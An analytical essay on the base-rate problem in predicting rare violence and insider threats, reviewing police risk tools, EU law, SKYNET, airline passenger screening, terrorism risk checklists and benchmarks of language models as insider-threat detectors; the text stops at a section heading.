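If a reviewer reads someone's file and closes it, that person loses some privacy and may never find out. A police visit can frighten a family, and it can turn violent if armed officers expect to meet a killer. An employer who learns of an investigation may suspend or dismiss the person. Someone detained for even a few days loses their liberty and may also lose their job. If the police keep a record of the visit, a later assessor may treat it as a warning sign, which makes another false alarm more likely.

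The same people can suffer these harms repeatedly. A novelist whose drafts set off the model may set it off every month, but the calculation treats each alarm as a separate event. The tenth needless visit to one person is probably worse than a first visit to somebody else.

The system can also harm people it never flags, who would not be counted as false alarms. Someone troubled by violent thoughts they don't intend to act on may stop telling a therapist or a chatbot about them if they expect the police to hear. They lose a chance of help, and so do the few who might have acted.

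Even an ordinary risk tool can make thousands of errors a year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, or about 11,000 a year at that rate of use. Some of these errors may have been underestimates, which harm future victims rather than the person assessed. The investigation also found that OxRec relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discrimination. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

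### The case for a low threshold when many could die

The 4.8% threshold for a police visit was based on a single assault. Suppose instead that each attack would kill 20 people, that a visit would prevent half of the attacks, and that 1,000 needless visits do as much harm as one death. Failing to visit an attacker then leads to 10 more deaths on average, which is as much harm as 10,000 needless visits, so the threshold falls to 0.01%.

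On these assumptions, the police should visit all 10,009 people in the city whom the model flags. They would reach 9 attackers and save about 90 lives, while the needless visits would do as much harm as 10 deaths. Low precision alone is therefore no argument against the visits. Someone who objects to them has to dispute the assumptions or reject weighing one person's harm against another's.

The most doubtful assumption is that visits prevent half of the attacks. Officers who come with only a model's score and some angry posts may find no crime, no weapon and no legal reason to do more. If visits prevented 1 attack in 100, failing to visit an attacker would do only as much harm as 200 needless visits. The threshold would then be about 0.5%, and the same 10,009 visits would save about 2 lives while doing harm equivalent to 10 deaths. More evidence can both raise the risk estimate and give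 officers something to act on.

The visits also use police time, which might save more lives elsewhere. For example, officers who followed up tips about people with a 1% risk would reach more than ten times as many attackers per visit.

When the possible harm is extreme, the rule can justify almost anything. If an attack could kill a million people and the other original assumptions stayed the same, the threshold for a visit would be 1 in 500 million. No model or historical record could distinguish that risk from one a hundred times smaller, so the decision would be guesswork. It makes more sense to use a low threshold for actions that place very little burden on harmless people, such as a second look, a check for weapon purchases or an offer of help, and to require stronger evidence for each more intrusive action.

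### When groups have different base rates

False alarms may also harm one group more than another. This was the subject of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

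Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group
- harmless people have the same average score in each group
- real threats have the same average score in each group

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. This holds for any method of scoring, including human judgement.

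Chouldechova independently proved a version for yes-or-no flags. It uses a rearranged form of the earlier formula linking precision (a) to the base rate (b):

false alarm rate = detection rate × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − a) / a]

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ. Suppose 100 of 100,000 people in group A are threats, and 10 of 100,000 in group B. A system finds 90% of the threats in each group, with a precision of 5%. It flags about 1,710 harmless people in group A and 171 in group B, so a harmless member of group A is ten times as likely to be flagged. If the system instead had the same 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate in both groups, precision would be about 15% in group A and 2% in group B.

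For rare threats, the gap between the two groups' false alarm rates looks small in percentage points, at 1.7% compared with 0.17%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Two base rates close to zero are always nearly equal in absolute terms. But the ratio between the false alarm rates stays at about ten to one however rare the threat is. Since almost everyone flagged is harmless, that ratio largely determines which group bears the burden of false alarms.

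*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes getting around the theorem by requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only of the decisions made with it. The paper shows that this can work for COMPAS, but it generally requires either different thresholds for different groups or less informative scores. With different thresholds, two people with the same risk can get different treatment, and the system implicitly treats a false alarm as worse for one of them.

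When a threat is very rare, nobody can be sure that base rates differ between groups. If the city has two groups of equal size and 7 of this year's 10 attackers come from one of them, a split at least that uneven would happen 34% of the time even if both groups had the same risk. A developer who builds the difference into the scores could be giving one group more false alarms because of a coincidence.

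### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Commission's guidelines give the example of a police system that uses only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* states that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and that the guidelines are not binding. Evans and Nance write in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* that companies that break the ban face fines of up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

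The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, with separate duties and a separate timetable. The guidelines also exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban. The Act as a whole doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, but it does apply to a system that police also use for law enforcement.

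According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban covers private companies when the law gives them public powers, when they act for the police, or when they need to predict individuals' crimes to meet a legal obligation, as banks may under money-laundering rules. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an employer watching for theft or a chatbot company scanning conversations on its own initiative, although data protection law still applies to them.

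The legal test concerns the kind of evidence and the role of the human, and doesn't set a minimum precision. Police cannot legally use a score based only on someone's profile, even if it is perfectly calibrated. A much less precise system may be lawful if it helps an officer assess a message describing a planned attack. The officer's assessment must be meaningful rather than symbolic, which is hard to guarantee if reviewers accept wrong advice as often as the radiologists did.

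## Evidence from attempts to predict terrorism

Governments have searched for terrorists among phone users, airline passengers and people the police already suspected. Most of their systems were much simpler than a language model, but the base rates were just as low, and some of the results are public.

### Too few attacks to learn from

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas and Harper set out the best-known objection to predictive data mining, the practice of searching records for patterns that earlier offenders showed. It works against credit card fraud because banks see thousands of frauds a year, many of them alike, and soon learn which alarms were right. Major terrorist attacks are far rarer and differ from one another. A model trained on the hijackers of September 11, 2001 might have flagged people who took flying lessons, which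 would not have helped find the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005.

In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". It did accept that data mining could help analysts decide which leads to follow.

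Language models weaken part of this argument. A model can use its general knowledge to recognise an attack plan, even one with a new method, so it doesn't need hundreds of past attacks as examples. But estimating how many of the people it flags would really attack still requires data on outcomes, which is as scarce as it was in 2006.

Jonas and Harper favoured using data to follow links from known suspects to other people. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA knew of two of the hijackers, who were living openly in the United States. Shared addresses and other records connected these two to some of the other hijackers.

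Following links from known terrorists raises the base rate, as starting from a tip-off does. Suppose 1 in 200 of a known terrorist's close contacts is involved in a plot. A model with a likelihood ratio of 90 would then have a precision of about 31%, compared with 0.09% in the imagined city of one million people.

The advantage shrinks quickly with each step away from a suspect. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, one step reaches 100 people, two steps reach 10,000 and three reach a million. Links also seem more informative in hindsight, when investigators know which of a hijacker's many contacts mattered. Tracing contacts won't find an attacker who has no contact with any known suspect.

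### SKYNET and the seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried searching a whole population for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces agency slides from June 2012 that describe the search, which covered some 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. Rather than trace calls from known phones, the analysts used 80 features of each phone's records to look for people whose travel and phone use resembled those of couriers.

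They had only seven known couriers. They held out each one in turn, trained a classifier to tell the others from random Pakistani phones, and then checked whether it could find the missing courier. They used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. The slides give the false alarm rate at the threshold where the classifier misses half of the couriers:

| Method | False alarm rate | Phones already under surveillance among the 500 highest scores |
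|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | not given |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 21 |

The extra phones came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". Analysts kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the classifier partly learned the analysts' existing idea of a courier.

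Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million phones would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The better classifier's rate of 0.008% would still produce about 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers, but if there were 100, the better classifier would find 50 of them, and only about 1% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers.

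Even these error rates are rough. Among 100,000 phones, 0.008% is 8 phones. Finding 4 of 7 couriers is compatible with a true detection rate from about 18% to 90%.

The 21 phones already under surveillance are better evidence. Random choice would have found fewer than one, so the classifier clearly ranked phones better than chance by that measure. However, the label is the agency's own suspicion, and the agency may have suspected some of those people because of how they travelled.

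Among phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the classifier gave the highest score to one that probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, whom the slide lists as working for Al Jazeera. The classifier could confuse a reporter with a courier because reporters who go to meet militants may well travel much as the militants' couriers do.

How the NSA used the scores is disputed. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* links the program to deaths in Pakistan and quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic". Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes Ball more fully, and there his criticism applies if the agency tested the model on the same records it had trained on. The analysts held out each courier from the training data, so the objection doesn't apply to the couriers,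 but the slides don't show clearly whether they also held out the harmless phones.

SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* doubts the claim about deaths and reports Ball's view that random forests are a good algorithm. The text of the slides doesn't mention strikes, describes the findings as preliminary, and presents the high-scoring phones as possible surveillance targets. Mic notes that nobody outside the agency knew whether people checked the results before anyone acted on them. The claim that SKYNET's errors killed thousands is therefore unproven, though a list with thousands of false alarms would be unfit for choosing whom to kill.

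### Airline passengers in the European Union

Airlines send EU governments a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with the itinerary, means of payment and baggage. National units automatically compare the records with police databases and with patterns officials wrote in advance. The European Commission's (2020) examples of suspicious signs include a needlessly long and expensive route, luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, and a ticket bought with a suspected trafficker's credit card. Staff must review every match before anyone acts on it.

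A database match usually concerns a person or document that the police are already looking for, so the main question is whether the match is correct. A pattern match is closer to a prediction, because it can pick out someone the police have never heard of.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, case C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that human reviewers had rejected the automated matches for at least five out of six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, cites similar figures for 2019, when automated checks flagged 0.59% of passengers and reviewers passed 0.11% of all passengers on to the authorities. Around four in five flags were therefore wrong, even though the checks wrongly flagged only about 1 passenger in 200.

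The system covers many serious crimes besides terrorism, including drug trafficking and child abduction, and a confirmed match means only that a reviewer thought the case deserved a closer look. These figures therefore don't measure the system's precision for terrorists. They don't measure its detection rate either, because nobody counts the dangerous passengers who produced no match.

The court still accepted the system because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. It held that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly. It also required the patterns to take account of circumstances that suggest innocence, and national units to give reviewers clear and objective criteria.

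The court was stricter about machine learning. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight given to each, without human review. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use may fall outside the wording of that rule, which is separate from the AI Act's ban on some crime prediction. But the court also raised an objection that does apply to language models. It said that when a program is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why it flagged someone, and that the person then has no effective way to challenge the result in court.

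The German government has published later figures in its answers to parliamentary questions. The table combines the government's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, which covers 2023, with its *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

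| Year | Passengers | Database matches | Pattern matches | Cases passed on after review | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125.7 million | 377,363 | 6,415 | 68,856 | 1,484 |
| 2024 | 153.7 million | 207,409 | 6,831 | 89,982 | 1,525 |
| 2025 | 176.9 million | 242,427 | 4,615 | 100,406 | 1,556 |

Reviewers rejected 58% of matches in 2024 and 59% in 2025. In 2023, the cases passed on amounted to only 18% of matches. Some or all of the large apparent improvement from 2024 onwards may come from a change in counting. The 2023 figures count every hit, while the later ones combine repeated hits on the same passenger and flight into one case.

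The police had already issued a search notice for every person whose arrest appears in the table. The arrests are good evidence that the system finds wanted people, at a rate of about one arrest per 114,000 passengers in 2025, but no evidence that it can predict who is dangerous.

Matches to the patterns would show whether prediction works, but they made up less than 2% of all matches in 2025. In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use: 53 for the federal police, 27 for customs and 3 for the federal criminal police. The government doesn't report how many pattern matches survived review or how many cases involved terrorism.

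### Watching behaviour at US airports

From the mid-2000s, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) posted officers at airports to look for signs of stress, fear or deception. The officers gave passengers points for signs on a list, and anyone with enough points faced extra screening or a conversation with the police. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Efforts to Validate TSA's Passenger Screening Behavior Detection Program Underway* (2010).

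About 2 billion passengers boarded at airports in the program between May 2004 and August 2008. Officers sent roughly 152,000 of them for extra screening and referred about 14,000 of those to the police, who arrested 1,083. The arrests were mostly for reasons such as immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents. According to the GAO, nobody knew whether the program had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

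The auditors also looked for misses, which few reviews of such systems do. They found at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots who had passed through airports with the program, at least 23 times in total. These figures don't give a true detection rate, because officers may never have watched those passengers, and someone flying home months before an attack may have no reason to look nervous.

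A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security found that behavior detection officers identified "high-risk" travellers more often than random selection did. *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (GAO, 2013) found weaknesses in that study, including that officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random. The study also defined "high-risk" by outcomes such as an arrest or possession of a forbidden item, which are far more common than terrorism and may have little to do with it.

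The same GAO report cited reviews of more than 400 studies of deception. The reviews found that people detect lies from behaviour about as well as chance or slightly better. In 2017 GAO checked the 178 sources that the TSA cited for its revised list of 36 signs. It found valid evidence in only three of the sources, and no valid evidence for 28 of the signs.

A language model could check transcripts or video for the same signs faster and more consistently than an officer, but that wouldn't make the signs any more informative.

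### Tools for people already under suspicion

Psychologists and police forces have built checklists for a smaller group, the people whom someone already considers a possible terrorist. The base rate is higher in this group, and assessors have more to go on than a booking or a phone record. Four of the best-known tools are:

| Tool | Items | How assessors score each item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
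| TRAP-18 | 8 warning behaviours and 10 longer-term characteristics | present, absent or unknown | a judgement on whether to monitor or actively manage the case |
| VERA-2R | 34 indicators, plus supplementary ones | low, moderate or high | an overall judgement by the assessor |
| ERG22+ | 22 factors, plus any others that seem relevant | strongly, partly or not present | a written account of what drives the person and what might help |
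| RADAR-iTE | 73 questions in the first version | fixed answers about observable events | a risk category |

TRAP-18, VERA-2R and ERG22+ are tools for *structured professional judgement*. The assessor works through a fixed list of factors, which makes it harder to overlook one, and then judges the case without adding up points. In TRAP-18, a single warning behaviour, such as preparing for an attack or telling a friend about one, is normally enough to call for active management. Longer-term characteristics alone, such as a grievance or a failed career, call for monitoring.

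RADAR-iTE, which the German federal criminal police developed with psychologists at the University of Konstanz, is more mechanical. Officers answer a set of questions from what they know of a person's life and behaviour, and fixed rules turn the answers into a risk category. German media reported in late 2017 that the tool was used on about 200 people whom police had considered potential attackers, and that nearly half were rated only a moderate risk. If the ratings are right, they would be very useful for deciding whom to watch.

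Researchers usually begin by checking whether two assessors give the same person the same ratings. A common measure is *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues) cites two very different results for TRAP-18. A 2015 study of terrorists in Europe found an average kappa of 0.895, while a 2023 study using a related measure found values from 0.20 to 0.63.

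It is harder to test whether the ratings are related to attacks. *Some TRAP-18 Indicators Discriminate Between Terrorist Attackers and Other Subjects of National Security Concern* (Meloy, Goodwill and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked. Four warning behaviours were more common among the attackers: preparing for an attack ("pathway"), seeing oneself as a warrior or agent of a cause ("identification"), a burst of activity, and believing that violence was the last resort.

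This comparison is far better than one between attackers and the general public, but more than half of the people in it were attackers, so it can't measure the warning signs' precision among real suspects. A file may also describe the warning signs more fully if its author already knows that the person became an attacker.

ERG22+ is a checklist that prisons in England and Wales use for extremist offenders. Researchers have studied the ratings of 171 offenders to see which items correlate. That helps in designing a checklist, but doesn't show who will offend again.

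Better evidence accumulates slowly because recorded cases of terrorist reoffending are rare. Of the 196 terrorist offenders released in Great Britain between 2013 and 2019, only 6 were convicted of another terrorist offence, according to the UK government. If a tool had rated 4 of those 6 as high risk, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Giving one prisoner a probability such as 3% or 12% would imply more precision than so few cases allow.

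Acting on a tool's assessment also makes its accuracy harder to measure. If assessors rate someone as dangerous, the police may arrest him for a lesser offence or a mentor may talk him out of violence. If he then doesn't attack, a follow-up study would count a correct warning as a false alarm. The makers of these tools mostly want them to guide supervision and support, so they leave out the probability and ask assessors to explain what might raise or lower the risk.

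### GPT-4o as a TRAP-18 rater

In a 2025 study, Acklin and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the assessor's coding. Two trained experts and GPT-4o rated the same anonymised real case, a man with severe paranoid psychosis and personal grievances. GPT-4o described the tool's items inaccurately at first, so the team gave it a 2,430-word teaching guide. It then rated the case from 2,850 words of material in under two minutes, while the experts took 2.5 and 3 hours.

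| Raters compared | Kappa, 8 warning behaviours | Kappa, 10 longer-term characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o and the first expert | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o and the second expert | 1.0 | 0.23 |

The experts also disagreed with each other on the longer-term characteristics, for example over whether a man who had married four times had failed to form lasting relationships. Some of the confusion came from the wording. When the team changed "failure to affiliate with" a group to "rejection by" a group, GPT-4o's answer on that item matched the experts'. But in the same run, its ratings on two other items also changed, one of them a history of criminal violence.

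The perfect score on the warning behaviours comes from eight ratings of one man, so it is limited evidence of accuracy. The team also ran GPT-4o five times on the same material, and only two runs matched the experts on all eight. Of the other three, one missed his fixation, one wrongly marked identification as present and one wrongly marked last resort as present. Identification and last resort are among the four signs that best separated attackers from other suspects in the 2019 comparison, and marking either one as present could move a case from monitoring to active management.

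The team asked for a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, but they asked in the prompt, which probably doesn't change the setting. They also told the model there to mark a factor as absent if the evidence was unclear, so missing information counted as a sign of lower risk.

Meloy, one of the study's authors, owns TRAP-18 and earns income from it, and the first expert rater conceived the project. Acklin and colleagues are nevertheless open about the study's limits. They recommend that a human code the case first and then run the model several times, and they leave it to later research to test whether the model's ratings predict violence.

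High agreement with experts wouldn't show that a model can predict who will attack, even across thousands of cases. Suppose the police have a list of 1,000 suspects, 10 of whom will attack. Experts mark 200 people as showing a warning behaviour, including 8 of the attackers. A model that reproduced all their marks would have a kappa of 1, but only 4% of the people it marked would attack, and it would miss two of the attackers.

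Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably make fewer mistakes reading the file. This would make them better assistants for the experts and might show which items are too vague for anyone to rate consistently.

### The shortage of attackers' texts

Instead of using a checklist, a developer could train a model directly on what attackers wrote. Computational linguists, who analyse large collections of text statistically, have tried this for years. Their main difficulty is finding texts, because few people carry out such attacks and even fewer leave writing related to them. Much of the research therefore relies on a few manifestos by people whose attacks are famous. A language model has probably been trained on many of these manifestos, or on news reports about them, so when it recognises one, it may be recalling its training data.

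Comparison texts are also hard to find. Posts from extremist forums are a better choice than ordinary blogs, but researchers who use them often have to assume that everyone on the forum is an extremist and that no one there has been violent. Some members may be journalists or curious visitors, and others may have committed violence that was never linked to their username.

Scrivens and colleagues partly overcame this problem for the Canadian section of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. A former right-wing extremist who had known some of the members offline identified which of them had been violent. The researchers could therefore compare violent and non-violent people in the same movement, who share much of the same vocabulary. However, the data set is small, and every label depends on that person's memory.

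Police and security agencies probably hold many more useful texts, including those of people they investigated and cleared. Sharing them with researchers would allow much better comparisons, although the number of attackers would still be small. In the meantime, models can help with the more modest task of searching text, which doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. An investigator with 50,000 of a suspect's messages can have a model search for every mention of a weapon, a target or a date, then read those passages and judge what they mean.

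## Evidence from insider-threat detection

US government agencies have long used the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, to look for spies among their own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed this practice, with particular attention to the Department of Energy's laboratories. Its worked example has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90:

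| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would look into 1,606 people to find 8 of the 10 spies. At the strict threshold, they would look into only 41 people but miss 8 of the spies. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that everybody passed would classify even more of them correctly, because so few employees are spies.

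The council thought that real polygraph screening would do worse than this. All 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, so the person taking the test knew which act the questions were about. Screening has no particular incident to ask about, so an examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and a loyal employee may be unsure how to answer.

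The council accepted that polygraph screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on what employees believe about the test. But it advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for action. Doctors can screen with an imperfect test when they can follow a positive result with a more accurate one, and the polygraph has no such follow-up.

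Monitoring computer activity has an advantage here. If a system flags someone for copying files, an analyst can check which files they were, where they went and whether the person's job required it.

### From activity logs to a verdict

Employers' systems record logins, emails, website visits, opened files and connected storage devices. Before a language model can assess these records, a developer has to decide how to present them and how much to show the model at once.

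*DMFI* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each employee's day into a short narrative. Six records might become two sentences: during working hours, the employee logged in and visited several websites; after hours, they emailed an outside address, opened a document and logged off. One fine-tuned model scores this narrative, and another scores the text of emails and web pages. A small neural network then combines the scores. In one example, an employee logged on at 1:34 a.m., connected a device and visited WikiLeaks, and the system scored the day 0.91.

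Kong and colleagues call this score calibrated, but they don't compare it with observed frequencies. About 20% of the daily sessions in their data were malicious. Even if 0.91 were the correct probability at that base rate, the odds correction would reduce it to about 0.004 in a workplace where 1 in 10,000 sessions was malicious.

Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, split detection between two language models. The first reads ten consecutive log events and rates them from 0 to 1 on 17 indicators, such as after-hours activity, use of removable storage and access unrelated to the person's job. It can also refer to similar events from the same person's past. The second reads a series of these ratings in order, without access to the logs, and labels each group of ten events benign or malicious.

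The pipeline in *OrgForge-IT* works more like a security team. A model reads all employees' activity a week at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two suspicious signs. A model then reads each escalated person's full timeline and chat messages, cites its evidence, and gives a verdict of innocent, suspicious or likely threat.

### The CERT dataset

Most research on insider threats uses simulated employees. Real logs are scarce because of privacy concerns and trade secrets, according to Jurišić and Tomičić (2026). *The Cert Dataset Decade*, their paper, reviews 131 studies that used the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed with ExactData. A program generates the ordinary activity of an imaginary organisation, and the developers add scripted incidents such as data leaks, theft of intellectual property and sabotage.

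Insiders are common in the versions researchers often use. In release 4.2, 70 of the 1,000 employees are insiders. Its documentation, *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, warns of an "unrealistically high amount of red team data", meaning simulated attacks. In release 5.2, 99 of the 2,000 employees are insiders, or about 1 in 20, which is roughly 500 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

The same release looks much more realistic if the unit is a log entry. Of its nearly 80 million entries, 10,328 are labeled as part of an incident, or about 1 in 7,700. But researchers rarely test on all the entries. Kong and colleagues kept only about four harmless sessions for each malicious one, and on release 4.2 they report a precision of 95%, a detection rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Their unit is one employee's activity on one day, so at that false alarm rate an employer with 1,000 staff would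 get about nine false alarms every working day.

A high share of insiders in the test data is fairly easy to correct for if the error rates are sound. It is harder to correct for harmless employees who may be too predictable. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Facade*, their paper on Google's own detection system, that CERT's randomly generated activity lacks the variety they see in a real company. A detector tested on CERT could therefore appear to raise far fewer false alarms than it would in practice, and changing the base rate wouldn't fix that.

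Results from a newer simulation, ChimeraLog, support this concern. Its project page, *Dataset and Source Code*, reports that existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT. CERT's developers knew that simulated data had drawbacks, and *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer) discusses its limitations and benefits.

### Four threats in 385 log messages

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* used new artificial logs instead of the CERT dataset. Two models classified 385 messages, 4 of which were threats, and repeated the task three times.

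| Model | Threats found in each run | False alarms in the three runs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 4 | 39, 35 and 42 | 9% to 11% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 4 | 169, 165 and 174 | 43% to 46% |

Both models found every threat, but on average 9.4% of Sonnet's alarms and 2.3% of GPT-4o's were real. In a separate set of 385 messages with no threats, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177.

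Sonnet also helped to generate the logs, which may have given it an advantage. Neither model could use much context, because the messages didn't form connected sequences of events. One threat was a failed attempt to open a command shell from an unapproved application, and a field in the log marked the application as unapproved. A model that sees only one such message can hardly tell an attack from a technician's mistake.

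The study also reports AUCs of 0.994 for Sonnet and 0.960 for GPT-4o. As printed, however, the formula for the score uses the true label, which a working detector wouldn't have. The score is the model's confidence for a real threat and one minus the confidence for an ordinary message. A model that was more than 50% confident in every answer, right or wrong, would get a perfect AUC, so the counts of false alarms are much better evidence.

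### Ten models in a simulated company

*OrgForge-IT* simulates 51 days at a company with three insiders. Jordan carelessly leaves a password or access key in code. Tasha is disgruntled and looks at other departments' records. Jax steals data, and also tricks a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logs in to Chris's account.

Each of the ten models looked for unusual employees in records from before the insiders began to misbehave. Eight models each flagged only 1 of the 48 harmless employees, a false alarm rate of about 2%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was 6%, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81%.

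In the main test, all ten models identified both Tasha and Jax. The scores don't cover Jordan, because a single careless act can't meet the requirement for two suspicious signs. The pipeline has a separate scanner for such cases, but the main results don't include it.

Eight of the ten models also judged Chris to be suspicious or a likely threat. Someone had logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device at a residential address, 17 minutes after Jax's call. Chris was working normally on his usual devices at the time, which is good evidence that the login came from an intruder. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 made this inference and cleared him. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his normal logins but still called him suspicious.

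This mistake differs from an alarm about an employee who merely worked late, because there was a real attack and the evidence did involve Chris's account. An investigator who found the same evidence might well think it confirmed the model's verdict, and a second model would probably blame Chris too.

The second stage worked much better for Llama 3.3 70B. The model had escalated 39 harmless people along with the two insiders, but it cleared 38 of the 39 after reading their files. *OrgForge-IT* still rules the model out for practical use, on the grounds that a system that investigates nearly everyone isn't detecting anything. That is a fair objection if people have to read the files. If a model reads them, the main drawbacks are the computing required and the loss of employees' privacy, which some employers might accept.

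The simulated logs are easier to interpret than most real ones. Some entries include explicit labels for logins from an unusual address or a new device, and the last step of Jax's data theft includes a field referring to the day the theft started. All ten models reconstructed the theft, but they might not have done so without that field.

### Precision in a real workforce

The table applies the false alarm rates from these two tests to a workforce in which 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 employees is an insider. It assumes that the error rates would be the same for real employees, that the system judges each employee once, and that it detects every insider, as the models did in both tests. For *OrgForge-IT*, it uses the rates on clean records, before any second stage.

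| Test and model | Unit counted in the test | False alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OrgForge-IT*, most models | employee | 2.1% | 4.6% | 0.48% |
| *OrgForge-IT*, Llama 3.3 70B | employee | 81% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 385 messages, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | log message | 10% | 0.98% | 0.098% |
| 385 messages, GPT-4o | log message | 44% | 0.22% | 0.022% |

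The system in the first row could be useful to an employer. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them insiders, it would flag all 10 along with about 210 harmless people, and a security team could quietly review those 220 or so files. If only one of the 10,000 were an insider, the team would read about 210 files to find that person, which might still be worthwhile if the company had valuable secrets.

Results in a real workplace would probably be worse. A perfect detection rate is weak evidence when it comes from only two insiders or four messages. The clean period in *OrgForge-IT* lasted less than three weeks, while a real employer monitors people all year. If 2% of harmless employees were flagged at random every 18 days, about a third of them would be flagged at least once a year.

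The bottom two rows are even more optimistic, because they treat each employee as a single log message. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 10% per message would flag 88% of harmless employees at least once within 20 messages. A practical system has to combine messages before it judges a person, and the test with 385 messages didn't measure how well a model can do that.

### Structured indicators and a misleading F1

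Alghamdi and colleagues tested their two-stage method on release 5.2 of CERT. They used 9,571 windows of ten consecutive events each, all from the 99 insiders, and 46% of the windows contained at least one malicious event.

The best combination of models had a detection rate of 94%, a precision of 49% and an F1 of 64%, compared with an F1 of 53% for the earlier language-model system used as a comparison. But a program that labelled every window malicious would have had a precision of 46% and an F1 of 63% on this test set. Six of the eight combinations tested had a lower F1 than this program.

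The published figures imply that the best combination of models flagged about 86% of the benign windows, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an alarm would raise the risk to about 1.1 in 10,000. With another pair of models, giving the first model the employee's past activity reduced the share of benign windows flagged from 87% to 67%, but the detection rate also fell, and the likelihood ratio was still about 1.1.

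This comparison was unusually hard because the benign windows came from shortly before or after an attack by the same person, and a window counted as malicious even if only one of its ten events was. The detector might do better at distinguishing malicious insiders from colleagues who never misuse anything. It also used two fairly small, compressed models, so current frontier models would probably give better ratings. Alghamdi and colleagues don't claim a false alarm rate for practical use.

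### What an explanation adds to an alarm

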